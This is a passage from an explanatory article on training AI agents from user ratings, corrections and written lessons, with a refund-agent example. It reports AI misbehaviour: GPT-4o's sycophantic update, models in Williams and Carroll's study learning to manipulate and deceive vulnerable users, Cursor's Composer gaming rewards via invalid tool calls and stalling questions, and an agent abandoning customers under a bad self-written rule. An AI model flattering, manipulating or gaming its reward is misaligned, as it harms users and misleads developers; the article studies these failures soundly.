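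| GPT-5.4 | 41.5% | 53.2% | 10.5% | 55.8% |

The gains are large, but they probably overstate the benefit. The annotators saw these proposals before choosing the final labels, so the proposals may have influenced some of the labels that match them.

A user's comment is harder to assess because it may be partly wrong. The models in these studies received traces and, in some conditions, correct answers or test reports, but not users' comments. The studies therefore don't directly test whether a comment makes a diagnosis better or worse.

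The factual part of an operator's comment, such as "wrong amount", would probably help locate the responsible step. Like a failing test, it describes what is wrong with the result but not where the error began. TrajAudit forms a first suspicion from the failing test, and when Wang and colleagues removed that stage, accuracy fell from 52.0% to 34.3%. A comment is less precise than a test, but it could narrow the search in the same way.

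The guess is riskier, and even accurate information can lead a model to look in the wrong place. Giving TrajAudit a correct solution to the coding task lowered its accuracy from 52.0% to 49.0%. Wang and colleagues suggest that the solution drew the model's attention to code changes and away from earlier planning mistakes. The drop is only three runs out of 102, so it could be chance, and the same solutions helped the methods that read the trace without such guidance. "Check your arithmetic" could do more harm because it is false. If it led FALAT to settle on step 7, the method's final comparison would cover only steps 5 to 9 and miss step 3.

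Researchers could measure the effect of an operator's comment by running the same method on the same failures with no comment, an accurate comment, and a plausible but mistaken guess. Until then, a developer can have the model choose a step before it sees the operator's explanation, and then have it check that explanation against the trace. In the refund run, that check would show that the arithmetic was correct.

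## How ratings become changes to the model's weights

Reinforcement learning needs only a score for each run, so a developer can train an agent on ratings without first deciding which step caused a failure. Training makes every action in a high-scoring run more likely and every action in a low-scoring run less likely. It relies on large numbers of runs to distinguish the steps that affected the score from those that didn't.

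### One score for all 12 steps

A common method is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), in which the agent attempts the same task several times and the software compares the results. If Rᵢ is the reward for run i and G is the number of runs in the group, the run's advantage is its reward minus the group's average:

Aᵢ = Rᵢ − (R₁ + R₂ + … + R_G) ÷ G

Every token the model wrote in run i gets this advantage. Training raises the probability of tokens with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of those with a negative one, with a push proportional to the size of the advantage.

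Suppose the refund agent handles the $240 order four times. In three runs it opens the current policy page, quotes $192 and scores 1. In the fourth it fails as before and scores 0. Subtracting the average score of 0.75 gives each successful run +0.25 and the failed run −0.75. All 12 steps of the failed run get −0.75, including the correct multiplication at step 7, though only step 3 introduced an error.

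The rule is less crude than it looks, because some of the same actions also occur in the successful runs.

| Action | Runs that contain it | Sum of advantages |
|---|---|---|
| Opening the current policy page | The three successful runs | +0.75 |
| Opening the old policy page | The failed run | −0.75 |
| Multiplying the order total by the refund rate | All four runs | 0 |
| Retrying after a timeout | The failed run | −0.75 |

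Training on this group makes the agent more likely to use the current page and less likely to use the old one, while the multiplication stays about as likely as before. But it also discourages the harmless retry as much as the old page, because in this group the retry happened only in the failed run.

More runs would correct that. If timeouts have nothing to do with success, a run with a retry gets +0.25 three-quarters of the time and −0.75 the rest, which averages to zero. Over four such runs, the average typically differs from zero by about 0.22, and over 100 runs by about 0.04. The average for opening the old page stays at −0.75, so it eventually stands out.

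Learning is slower on long runs because each score is applied to more steps that had nothing to do with the result. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026) surveys 69 papers on credit assignment and describes agent runs of 10 to more than 100 turns. It estimates that the signal for each action in a 100-turn run is roughly 100 times weaker, relative to the noise, than in a single-turn answer. It also cautions that no single multiplier applies in every case, so the figure is best read as a warning about long runs. In one study that Zhang cites, agents that learned from end-of-run scores ended up repeating the same safe actions.

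The comparison also needs at least one success and one failure. If the search tool can find only the old policy page, all four runs quote $120, every advantage is zero, and the agent learns nothing from a mistake it makes every time. Groups with no success are common on hard tasks. *InT* (Yang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) found that on a set of olympiad-level math problems, more than 80% of groups contained no success at the start of training.

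### One attempt and few ratings

A deployed agent normally handles each task once. For example, a company would not process a customer's refund four times to compare the results. With only one run, the group's average equals that run's score, so the advantage is always zero.

Developers can instead subtract the average score on other tasks. This produces the same update on average but adds noise, because a run's advantage then partly reflects how hard the request was. A run that failed on a complicated refund would get the same advantage as one that failed on a simple refund.

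Ratings are also scarce. If users rate 2% of runs and 20% of all runs contain a retry, a developer needs about 25,000 runs to collect 100 rated runs with a retry.

Averaging removes the accidental blame on the retry, but it can't reveal a mistake that doesn't lower the ratings. If customers who don't know the refund policy rate a quote of $120 as highly as a correct one, the average advantage for opening the old page will be near zero, however many runs the developer collects.

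### Learning from unpaired labels

Some earlier methods for training on human judgments needed pairs of answers to the same request, with a label for the better one. Deployed agents rarely produce such pairs. *KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) instead trains a model on single answers, each labeled only good or bad.

KTO compares the model in training with a frozen copy of the model it started from. For a request x and an answer y, it calculates

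r = log [P(y | x) under the current model ÷ P(y | x) under the frozen copy]

The value r is positive if training has made the answer more likely. The method maximizes σ(β(r − z)) for a good answer and σ(β(z − r)) for a bad one, where σ is a curve that rises from 0 to 1, β sets how sharply the method responds, and z estimates how far the model has moved from the frozen copy in general. The curve flattens at both ends, so an answer whose probability has already changed a lot has little further effect. Developers can also give good and bad labels different weights, which helps when one kind is much rarer.

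KTO works without pairs, but it doesn't identify the step responsible for a failure. A run's log-probability is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, so a thumbs-down on the refund run pushes down the probability of all 12 steps with the same multiplier. As with GRPO, only comparison across many runs could separate step 3 from the rest.

### Scoring individual steps

One remedy is to use a process reward model, which scores each step instead of the whole run. Zhang describes an early version for math, Math-Shepherd, which completes the solution from each step several times and marks the step as correct if enough of the continuations reach the right answer. The method requires a known right answer so that a program can grade every continuation. A human rater who clicked thumbs-down once can't grade hundreds of continuations.

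A language model can score the steps without being given the right answer, which makes this scoring much easier to use with ratings. But the scores depend on the model correctly identifying which step went wrong, and on long runs it often picks the wrong one.

Another remedy is to train a model to predict the final reward from any point in a run. Researchers call this prediction a value estimate. Each step's credit is the change in the estimate, much like the changes in success rate that Shen and colleagues measured by restarting a coding agent. AgentPRM, one of the methods in Zhang's survey, learns these estimates from recorded runs, which avoids restarting the agent at every step. Its developers report that it needed about one-eighth as much data as scoring by restarts.

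Developers could train a value estimate on human ratings, but it would predict ratings rather than correctness. If customers accept a $120 quote almost as readily as a correct one, the prediction barely falls at step 3, so the estimate doesn't identify that step as the error. SWEET-RL, another method in the survey, gives the scoring model information that the agent lacks, such as the correct answer. For the refund agent, that could be the current refund policy, which a thumbs-down doesn't provide.

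In Yang and colleagues' method, Intervention Training (InT), a model compares its failed math solution with a written reference solution, finds the first wrong step, and writes a replacement for that step alone. Training then makes the correct steps before the error and the replacement step more likely, and leaves out everything after the error.

They tried the corrections on 334 problems that the model had failed 128 times in a row. In the table, a problem counts as solved if at least one of 32 continuations succeeded.

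| What the model continued from | Problems solved | Continuations that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Its original wrong step | 29 | 0.07% |
| A correction written without the reference solution | 47 | 0.17% |
| A correction written with the reference solution | 80 | 1.56% |

Most of the gain came from the reference solution. Some of that gain may come from useful information in the replacement step, not only from locating the error correctly, although the researchers discarded corrections that contained the final answer. After InT and a further round of ordinary reinforcement learning, accuracy on IMO-AnswerBench, another set of olympiad-level problems, was nearly 14% higher than the original model's.

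For the refund agent, the closest equivalent to a reference solution would be a record of how a competent employee handled the same order. A correction such as "the refund should be $192" contains only the final answer.

*Targeting Pivotal Decisions for Credit Assignment in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Jung, Neelgund Ramesh and colleagues, 2026) uses a judge's opinion only to decide what to test. The judge compares successful and failed runs of the same task and picks a short segment of a successful run that may explain the difference. The software restores the environment to its state just before and just after the segment, and runs the agent to the end several times from each point. If the runs that start after the segment succeed more often, training gives the steps in that segment extra credit.

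In the group of four refund runs, the judge might pick the step where a successful run opened the current page. If the agent succeeds 75% of the time from just before that step and always succeeds from just after it, the step earns a bonus proportional to the 25-point difference. The method doesn't change the penalties in failed runs, so the failed run's correct multiplication would still get −0.75. On household, shopping and search tasks with automatic checks, the method raised average performance over GRPO by a relative 9.91% for one small model and 7.12% for another.

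| Remedy | What it needs beyond a human rating |
|---|---|
| Step scores from restarts | A way to restart from each step and an automatic check of every ending |
| Step scores from a language model | No correct answer, but nothing confirms the scores |
| Learned value estimates | Many scored runs, with scores that reflect real success |
| A corrected first error (InT) | A reference solution |
| Testing a segment (Jung and colleagues) | An environment that software can restore, an automatic check, and both successes and failures on the same task |

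A better judge can't always make up for missing replays. Zhang proves that a log may not even show whether an action helped or hurt. Suppose the refund agent retries a payment exactly when the first request is lost, and always succeeds. Half of all first requests are lost, but the log doesn't record which. Suppose first that retrying a request that got through does nothing, and that a lost payment stays lost unless the agent retries. Always retrying would then succeed 50 percentage points more often than never retrying. Now suppose instead that retrying a request that got through pays the customer twice, and that the payment system recovers lost requests by itself. Always retrying would then succeed 50 points less often than never retrying. The logs would be identical in both cases, so no model could tell the cases apart by reading them.

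### OpenClaw-RL and the user's next message

*OpenClaw-RL* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that trains OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent, while people use it. The system, first released in March 2026, takes its training signal from whatever happens after each action, such as the user's reply or the result of a tool call. A server runs the model and records each output along with what followed it.

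A judge model reads the output and what followed, then scores the output +1, 0 or −1. Wang and colleagues instruct it to treat a request for a change as negative feedback, even if the user doesn't complain, and to score an action positively if a tool returns a result without an error. The system has only one response to each prompt, so it can't subtract a group average and instead uses the score itself as the advantage.

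The same judge also decides whether the reply contains information that could have improved the output. If it does, the judge writes a hint of one to three sentences. The software adds the hint to the original prompt and has a model recalculate the probability of each token in the output it has already produced. In the simplest version, the advantage for each token is

log P(token | prompt with hint) − log P(token | prompt without hint)

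If the hint cuts a token's probability from 60% to 30%, the advantage is log(0.5), or about −0.69, and training makes that token less likely. The full version compares the model's four most likely tokens at each position and caps the difference, because extreme values made training unstable. When the judge writes several hints, the software picks the one that produces predictions with the most overlap with the model's own. The training step adds this update to the one from the judge's score and runs after every 16 samples.

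Learning from hints has a clear advantage over learning from a thumbs-down, since a remark such as "you should have checked the file first" can change specific words instead of penalizing the whole output. But both updates apply to the output just before the message. For personal agents, the judge receives only that output and what immediately followed it.

In the refund run, this could reverse the blame. Suppose the agent uses a calculator at step 7, and the operator's comment arrives as the next message after step 12. Under the published instructions, the judge would probably score the run like this:

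| Step | What came next | Likely score | Did the step introduce an error? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3: opens the old policy page | The page loads normally | +1 | Yes |
| 7: multiplies $240 by 50% | The calculator returns $120 | +1 | No |
| 9: calls a tool | The tool times out | 0 or −1 | No |
| 12: quotes $120 | "Wrong amount, check your arithmetic" | −1 | No, it passed on the earlier one |

Training would reward the agent for opening the old page. The hint from the last message would probably be about the arithmetic. Since half of $240 is $120, the hint might barely change the probability that the agent writes $120.

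A correct hint could also mislead the agent. The hint "The refund should be $192" would make that figure more likely at step 12, but the old page would still be in the conversation. The agent could learn to quote amounts that contradict the policy it has read, instead of learning to open a different page. Wang and colleagues note that the hint-based update holds the preceding text fixed at each token and omits the effect of a different choice on what follows.

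### Results from simulated users

Wang and colleagues tested the personal version with language models playing a student, a teaching assistant and a teacher. These simulated users used OpenClaw to solve, grade and comment on grade-school math problems. The student wanted answers without obvious signs of AI, such as bold text and numbered lists. The teaching assistant wanted comments of at least 100 tokens, and the teacher wanted warm phrases such as "well done!" The researchers counted the sessions it took before the agent's first response met the user's preference three times in a row.

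| Method | One model trained on all three users | A separate model for each user |
|---|---|---|
| Scores and hints together | 10.3 sessions | 15.0 sessions |
| Scores only | 14.1 | 21.1 |
| Hints only | 29.7 | 29.4 |
| Mem0, which stores memories outside the weights | 14.5 | 15.1 |

Combining the two signals clearly helped. But with a separate model for each user, the combined method did no better than storing memories, which doesn't change the weights. The results are averages of five trials with a small model. A larger model didn't learn faster.

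These preferences also suit the method unusually well. Bold text or a cold tone appears in the message the user complains about, so it is correct to attribute the complaint to the latest output. The experiment is good evidence that an agent can learn what style a user prefers from their replies, but it can't show whether the method finds an error made nine steps earlier.

The Decoder's *OpenClaw-RL trains AI agents "simply by talking"* reported results from the first version of the paper. In that version, a personalization score rose from 0.17 to 0.76 for the student and from 0.22 to 0.90 for the teacher after eight training steps. The current version counts sessions instead, so the two sets of results aren't directly comparable.

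Wang and colleagues also trained agents on tasks with automatic checks. Adding a judge's step scores to the final result raised accuracy from 0.19 to 0.25 for agents that called tools, tested on competition math, and from 0.31 to 0.33 for agents that operated a desktop, tested on tasks from the training set. In the tool-calling tests, the judge saw the problem and the earlier steps but couldn't use anything that happened after the tool's reply, so a complaint at step 12 would not change the score for step 3.

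The researchers warn that misleading corrections or malicious instructions could poison the model, and call for stronger filtering of the training data. But filtering out malicious users would not remove the refund operator, who was trying to help.

### Earlier work on delayed and changing feedback

Researchers faced a simpler form of this timing problem long before language-model agents existed. In TAMER (2009), Knox and Stone had people reward or punish a learning program as they watched it act. A person takes a moment to react, and by then the program may have moved on to another action, so TAMER spread each reward or punishment over the actions the person had probably just seen.

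This works when the delay comes from human reaction time, which is short and fairly predictable. It wouldn't help much with the refund run, where the nine-step gap between the error and the complaint has nothing to do with how quickly the operator reacts. Spreading the complaint over the last three steps would assign blame to steps 10 to 12.

Another difficulty is that people's feedback depends on how the learner has been behaving. A trainer may praise an action when it is an improvement and stop once it has become routine. COACH, which MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues introduced in 2017, therefore treats each signal as a judgment of whether the action was better or worse than the learner's usual behavior, which is what an advantage measures.

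OpenClaw-RL also uses a raw score as an advantage, though it does so because it has only one run per prompt. COACH's view partly supports that choice when users judge the agent against its recent performance. But when users judge this way, old ratings can be misleading. An operator might give a thumbs-up to a correct refund after a week of wrong ones, then give no feedback on equally good work a month later. A developer who trained on ratings from both periods would see less praise for the same behavior in the later one.

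### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Ratings can also teach a model to please people. On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on April 27 and began restoring the previous version the next day.

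The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believes this and other changes together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also says user feedback can favor agreeable answers and probably amplified the shift toward sycophancy. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI attributed the problem to focusing too much on short-term feedback.

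The tests before release had mostly looked good, but none of them measured sycophancy. The small group of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the positive signals from users. The user trial relied partly on the same kind of feedback as the new reward, so it was a poor way to discover that the feedback was misleading.

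OpenAI changed several things at once, including how the model used its memory of past conversations, so the episode doesn't isolate the effect of thumbs ratings. The company's explanation is also an early assessment. The episode still shows that a signal can be useful at a low weight and harmful when a developer gives it too much weight or weakens the other rewards that limited its influence.

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes a similar limit for another signal, users' "Love" reactions. The researchers trained a reward model to predict how often users would give a response this reaction. Across ten past updates, its predictions correlated closely with the rate among real users (r = 0.95). The researchers still recommend combining the reward model with separate checks of helpfulness, accuracy and safety, because on its own it would mainly reward a positive tone.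 A reward model can therefore predict users' reactions accurately and still be a poor guide to whether an agent did its job.

Williams and Carroll (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, studied what can happen under stronger pressure. They trained language models with reinforcement learning on feedback from simulated users, some of whom would reward manipulation. The models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving appropriately with everyone else.

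This targeting would make the problem hard to find. If a developer checked 100 conversations at random, only about two would involve a vulnerable user, and a developer who checked none of those users' conversations would find nothing wrong. The users were simulated, so the 2% figure shows that targeting is possible but not how often it happens in deployed products.

### Live training at Cursor

Cursor, which makes a coding tool, trains its Composer model on the behavior of real users. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe the process in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, which Daily Dose of Data Science dates to March 2026. Cursor collects billions of tokens from users' sessions, converts users' responses into rewards, updates the weights, and tests the new version before releasing it. This cycle can produce a new version every five hours.

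Because the cycle is short, the model in training is nearly always the one that produced the data. Jackson and colleagues say the signal is still noisy, and that they need large batches to see progress. Cursor has enough traffic for this, but a company whose agent handles a few hundred refunds a week doesn't.

In a comparison with real users, the share of the agent's edits that stayed in the code rose by 2.28%, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. These gains are modest, and the account doesn't include sample sizes or margins of error. Still, whether an edit stays in the code is probably better evidence than a thumbs-up, because users have to work with the code afterward.

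Composer also learned to avoid bad scores. Cursor had been discarding examples in which the model made an invalid tool call, so the model learned to make one when it was likely to fail a task. This kept the failure from counting against it. Cursor fixed the problem by including invalid calls as negative examples.

In another case, part of the reward depended on Composer's edits, and the model learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions. Cursor changed the reward after noticing that the rate of editing had begun to fall sharply. Meta had found the opposite bias in its chat data, where the reward for predicted thumbs-up favored long answers over clarifying questions, but neither company's reward measured whether a question was necessary.

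Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is more likely to be caught in live training, because real users who are trying to get work done will object. This is true of failures that users notice, and it explains how Cursor could treat each trick as a bug report. The argument is weaker for silent failures, such as a change that introduces a security flaw. That change may stay in the code for months, and if lasting edits earn a reward, it would be rewarded as a success.

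Most of Composer's interactions are short, and users respond within an hour of a suggested edit. Cursor expects agents to work for longer in the background, which would make feedback less frequent but clearer, because users would judge a finished result. Those judgments should be better evidence of whether the whole task succeeded, but the training procedure would have fewer scores to divide among many more steps.

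## How ratings become written lessons, and how the lessons go wrong

Training can spread one score over all 12 steps of a run and rely on later runs to show which steps mattered. A written lesson, however, has to state what the agent should do differently, so a person or a model must first decide what went wrong, often from a single run. If that decision is wrong, the agent will read a wrong instruction in every later run that looks similar.

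### From a comment to a stored rule

*Trajectory-Informed Memory Generation for Self-Improving Agent Systems* (Fang, Isahagian and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical process, built at IBM. A language model reads the trace and sorts the agent's reasoning into analysis, planning, checking and reflection. It then looks for the decisions behind the outcome and tries to separate the immediate cause of a failure from the root cause, because a run that fails at step 15 may have gone wrong at step 3. It writes short tips based on this diagnosis. The system removes details specific to one case, groups similar tips and merges duplicates. When a new task arrives, the system adds the stored tips that best match it to the agent's prompt.

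The process can use a verdict on whether the run succeeded. Without one, the system infers the outcome from the agent's own remarks, which is risky because agents often never acknowledge their first mistake.

Suppose this system receives the trace of the refund run and the operator's comment, "wrong amount, check your arithmetic". The trace contains a calculation at step 7 and the operator blames the arithmetic, so a calculation error is the obvious diagnosis. The model writes the lesson "double-check the arithmetic before quoting a refund", which is sensible advice but would not prevent the same failure.

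Fang and colleagues warn that generic advice such as "be careful with API calls" has little value, and they want tips that name a concrete check. But a concrete tip can still concern the wrong step. For example, "Multiply the order total by the refund rate twice and compare the results" is specific, but following it would leave the $120 quote unchanged.

A correction carries a different risk. The model could turn "the refund should be $192" into "refund 80% of the order total", which is right today but only duplicates the current refund policy. When the company next changes the policy, the lesson will be out of date, just like the page that caused the original failure. "Check the date of a policy page before using it" would stay useful for longer, but the correction contains nothing about dates. To learn that lesson, the model would have to find the two versions of the page and compare them.

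### Verdicts and corrections in a simulated bank

*Learning on the Job* (Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem, 2026) directly compared lessons from verdicts with lessons from corrections. The agent in the study works for a simulated bank. It talks to customers played by another language model, searches about 700 policy documents for the rules, and uses tools to change records in a database. A task counts as a success only if the database ends up in the right state.

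The agent attempted the same 97 tasks in each of four rounds. The researchers tested three versions of it, all of which could search the policy documents. The model's weights never changed. One version kept no memory between rounds. The other two started with an empty memory and received feedback after each run on whether they had succeeded. One of these two also received the correct sequence of actions after each failure.

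After each run, the same model reread the conversation along with the feedback and wrote a lesson that paired a customer situation with an action. When the feedback was only a verdict of failure, the model could only warn against what it had done, and the researchers told it not to guess the right answer. This restriction is sensible, but the model still had to decide which of its actions to warn against. After the refund run, a warning against quoting 50% might prompt the agent to look for a newer policy, but a warning against retrying after a timeout wouldn't help.

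The table gives results for Mistral Large, an open-weights model. The average success rate, which the paper calls pass^1, covers all four rounds.

| Measure | No memory | Verdicts only | Verdicts and corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average success rate | 0.064 | 0.103 | 0.170 |
| Tasks solved in the first round | 6 | 5 | 9 |
| Tasks solved in the fourth round | 7 | 14 | 23 |
| Solved at least once, of 84 tasks the no-memory agent never solved | 0 | 5 | 22 |
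| Chance that a success is repeated in the next round | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.65 |

Even a one-bit verdict helped, though corrections helped considerably more. The verdict didn't identify the faulty step, but the agent faced the same task again, so it could keep an approach that had worked and avoid one that hadn't.

The no-memory agent's score on the 84 unsolved tasks is zero by definition, because these are the tasks it failed four times. With four more attempts at each, it would probably have solved a few by luck, so luck may also explain some of the five successes with verdicts and some of the 22. The paper's task-by-task results show that the agent solved three of the 22 in the first round, before it had any lesson about them, and solved 13 of the 22 in only one round out of four. Still, luck is unlikely to explain a gap as large as the one between 22 and five.

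The retention figures, 0.88 for verdicts and 0.65 for corrections, don't establish that agents retain lessons from verdicts better, because they also depend on how hard the solved tasks were. The no-memory agent retained nothing, yet it repeated its successes at a rate of 0.61 because some tasks are easy enough to solve most of the time. It had also solved 11 of the 16 tasks that the agent with verdicts solved. Corrections let the agent solve harder tasks, which were harder to solve twice. The figures also rest on few cases, with 23 repeats out of 26 for verdicts and 28 out of 43 for corrections. Still, an agent with access to correct rules lost about a third of its successes in the next round.

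The researchers repeated the comparison of corrections with no memory on a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 5. With corrections, its average success rate rose from 0.248 to 0.397, and its chance of repeating a success rose from 0.70 to 0.83. They didn't test verdicts alone on this model because of the cost.

These results probably overstate what a company would gain from its operators' feedback. The benchmark's program produced all the feedback, so it contained no errors. The agent that received corrections also saw a comparison of its actions with the correct ones, so the experiment supplied most of the diagnosis. The operator in the refund case could supply the right amount, but not the actions that should have led to it.

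Tablan and colleagues also ran each condition only once, so their margins of error don't cover variation between runs. All three work for The Memory Company, which makes Spark, the memory system they tested, though they released their data and test software.

The researchers told the agent to treat the policy documents as authoritative if a lesson conflicted with them, which normally protects the agent from bad lessons. But in the refund case, if the old policy page is still online, an agent that has correctly learned "refund 80%" could set the lesson aside and follow the page.

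### Lessons from failures that the agent diagnosed itself

A deployed agent often gets no correction, and on most runs it gets no verdict either. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evolving Agents Can Repair Failures but Struggle to Generalize from Them*, studied what an agent can learn under those conditions. They collected tasks that a model had failed three times, had it attempt them again, and let it write lessons only from the runs that failed. No person commented on the runs and the researchers hid the verdicts, so the lessons came entirely from the agent's reflection on its traces.

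The study covered ten models and three ways of storing lessons: as separate memories, as one document of instructions, and as a collection of general and specialized guidance. The tasks were household chores in a text-based world, customer service, web browsing and online shopping. To test the lessons, the researchers had the agent retry the task that had produced a lesson and attempt a fixed set of new tasks.

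The lessons fixed some of the original failures but rarely brought lasting gains on new tasks, and some agents got worse. On a test site modeled on Reddit, one small model went from completing seven of 27 new tasks (25.9%) to completing two (7.4%). GPT-5.6 Sol's average score on new shopping tasks fell from 31.1 to 23.8 out of 100. A mid-sized Qwen model was one exception, improving from 21.6 to 32.2 on the same shopping tasks. More practice didn't close the gap between fixing old failures and improving on new tasks, even when the researchers extended the household test to 800 tasks.

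To find out why, annotators compared a sample of the lessons with the runs they were drawn from. The ranges in the table cover 11 combinations of model, storage method and type of task. A single update to the agent's lessons could contain several kinds of error.

| Error | Example | Share of reviewed updates |
|---|---|---|
| False success | An agent searched ten drawers for a statue, found it on a shelf, left it there and ran out of steps. Its lesson recommended the exhaustive search. | 19.7–43.8% |
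| Misattribution | An agent settled for a shop category with a similar name to the one requested. Its lesson recommended checking the page's labels, which it had already done. | 24.6–53.2% |
| Distortion | "Go back before starting a new search" became "always go back from a results page". | 19.5–35.1% |
| Harmful guidance | An agent concluded that it should hand a customer over to a human after three failed explanations, even if it could still try other repairs. | 23.0–43.2% |

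The misattribution rates are consistent with how often models miss the labeled step when they search a trace for it. The stronger model, GPT-5.6 Sol, generally made fewer errors, but it still misattributed the failure in 24.6% to 39.0% of its updates. Annotators use judgment to classify these errors, so the exact rates are uncertain.

An agent can distort a lesson even when its diagnosis is right. In the shopping example, the agent correctly worked out that the site rejects a new search from a results page, but it left out the condition when it wrote the rule. An agent that followed the rule as written could never open a product.

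Zhao and colleagues examined two later runs in which the agent had the rule about three failed explanations. In one, a customer asked which buttons to press to turn on data roaming. The agent was about to explain, but then cited the rule and transferred the customer to a human. In the other, the agent repeatedly told the customer to look for a menu item called "run_speed_test", which was the name of an internal diagnostic. When the customer couldn't find it, the agent treated this as a reason to give up. Both runs failed before the agent had tried all the possible repairs. The researchers note that they didn't rerun either one without the rule, so they can't be sure that the agent would otherwise have succeeded.

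A thumbs-down should prevent at least some lessons of the false-success kind, since the agent would know that the run had failed. When the researchers revealed the verdicts, performance on new tasks improved, but not by much, even though their feedback contained more information than a thumbs-down. It included scores and, where available, the actions that the agent should have taken. Letting the agent go back and investigate a failure for another ten turns also brought limited gains.

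Learning from successful runs helped more. A successful run contains a whole procedure that works, whereas a failed run mostly shows what to avoid. But the successful runs came from different and easier tasks, which the model had solved three times out of three, so some of the benefit may come from the choice of tasks. A company that collected thumbs-up runs for this purpose would also collect the mistakes in them, which raters rarely see.

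The most surprising result was that correct lessons often didn't help agents with new tasks. In five setups, the researchers tested agents with only the lessons that annotators had verified. The agents repaired slightly more of their original failures in all five, but in four they did no better on new tasks than an agent without lessons. The verified lessons were too closely tied to the steps and conditions of the original task.

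### Whether a lesson helps with other tasks

Tablan and colleagues supplied reliable feedback and retested the agent on the same tasks, while Zhao and colleagues withheld feedback and added new tasks. Both groups found that a lesson can help an agent with the task that produced it without helping much on other tasks.

The bank experiment, designed to study repeated tasks, also contains some evidence on this point. By the end of the first round, the agent had stored lessons from most of the other tasks. If those lessons had carried over to new tasks, it should have clearly beaten the no-memory agent in that round. It solved five tasks with verdicts and nine with corrections, compared with six without memory. Claude Sonnet 5 solved 26 with corrections and 22 without memory. Tablan and colleagues consider these differences too small to matter. They suggest that there was little to carry over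 because each task in the benchmark depends on its own rule.

They also respond to the objection that the agent had merely stored the answers. They argue that the simulated customer behaved differently each time, so the agent had to recognize when a rule applied. In another test, each model read the lessons the other had written with the help of corrections. Mistral Large's average success rate rose from 0.064 to 0.289, and Claude Sonnet 5's rose from 0.248 to 0.314. This is good evidence that one model can use another's lessons, but both models were working on the same 97 tasks, so it doesn't show that the lessons apply to new ones.

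A successful retry is therefore weak evidence of a correct diagnosis. The lesson "quote $192 for this order" would repair the refund run even if nobody had noticed the old policy page, but it would fail on an order for $100.

Other studies, which drew lessons from successes as well as failures, have found larger gains on new tasks. Tips from Fang and colleagues' system raised one measure of success on new tasks in simulated apps by up to 14.3 percentage points. In *Don't Just Trust Your Memory* (Lee, Choi and colleagues, 2026), an agent's average score on new tasks in five benchmarks rose from 79.5 to 87.0 when it received lessons from both successful and failed practice runs. These results fit Zhao and colleagues' finding that successful runs make better teaching material.

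Similarity between tasks also seems to help. In *Review the Episodes, Refine the Lessons*, Yao, Zou and colleagues (2026) had GPT-6 Astra control a simulated two-armed robot. The model practiced each task up to 15 times and rewrote a short file of lessons after each attempt. The researchers then froze the file and tested the robot in scenes it hadn't practiced in. On 19 tasks whose layout could change, the robot succeeded 85.3% of the time with the lessons and 67.4% of the time with only a description of the task's stages. It did at least as well on unfamiliar layouts as on familiar ones. In the median test run, only 11% of the positions it moved to were within a centimeter of a stored one, so it wasn't simply replaying stored movements.

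The benchmark gave Yao and colleagues' agent the outcome of each practice run. When the researchers withheld this information on eight tasks, the success rate during practice fell from 73.8% to 65.0%. The model could therefore judge much of its own work, but knowing the outcome still helped.

A robot sees the effect of each movement in its camera images almost at once, so it can easily connect a missed grasp with the movement that caused it. The refund agent lacks this advantage, because nothing looks wrong when it opens the old page. But refund requests resemble each other, as the robot's scenes do, so a correct lesson about the dates of policy pages might well carry over from one order to the next. The difficulty is getting a correct lesson, and Yao and colleagues' method doesn't check lessons before saving them. They name filtering out "spurious lessons" as future work.

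### Why bad lessons persist

A new failure may not expose a bad lesson. In *DeepEdu-F*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) found that similar failures can keep coming back while the lessons pile up. They followed an agent through 500 financial calculation tasks. After each task, a model compared the agent's work with the correct answer, diagnosed any error and updated a "playbook" of lessons. The agent failed 142 tasks, and 115 of those failures (81.0%) resembled at least one later failure. Seventeen resembled 20 or more later failures.

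The lessons may still have helped. The researchers didn't run an agent without them, and such an agent might have failed more often. They also used software to judge whether failures were alike by comparing the model's written diagnoses, so two failures could match because the model had described different errors in similar words. And the feedback came from correct answers instead of people. But writing down a lesson after a failure did not reliably prevent another one like it.

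In another test, on labeling financial data, the system could add lessons but never change or remove them. Accuracy peaked at 56.95% after 150 training steps. By step 1,000, the playbook contained 919 lessons totaling about 147,000 tokens, accuracy had fallen to 6.85%, and the grading program could find no final answer in 71.8% of the agent's responses. The agent seems to have stopped following its basic instructions because the playbook contained so much advice, which could happen even if every lesson were true.

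Nguyen and colleagues therefore let the model revise, merge and delete lessons, and showed it confirmed past failures similar to the current one. Together, these changes raised accuracy from 70.0% to 80.5% on the calculations and from 53.6% to 59.7% on the labeling task.

Deleting bad lessons works only if the system can identify them. In Nguyen and colleagues' system, a model tags each lesson the agent cites as helpful, neutral or harmful. The system can delete a lesson as harmful only when its harmful tags outnumber its helpful ones by at least four. The lesson "Double-check the arithmetic" would probably never meet that threshold. Suppose the agent cites it in 100 refund runs and succeeds in 90 of them because the search tool happens to find the current policy page. The lesson could collect 90 helpful tags for successes it didn't cause. In the ten failed runs, the model would have little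 reason to tag it as harmful, since checking a sum is reasonable advice.

Successful runs can produce wrong lessons in the same way, because a thumbs-up doesn't identify the steps that made the run succeed. Tablan and colleagues found they had to give their model a list of the actions that had changed the bank's records, to keep it from crediting whatever happened last, such as a polite goodbye.

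Lee and colleagues tested a version of ExpeL, an earlier method, that draws rules from successful runs. One rule said that a task involving a lamp is finished once the object sits beside the lit lamp, although the run it was drawn from contradicts this. An agent that followed the rule failed a task it could solve without any lessons.

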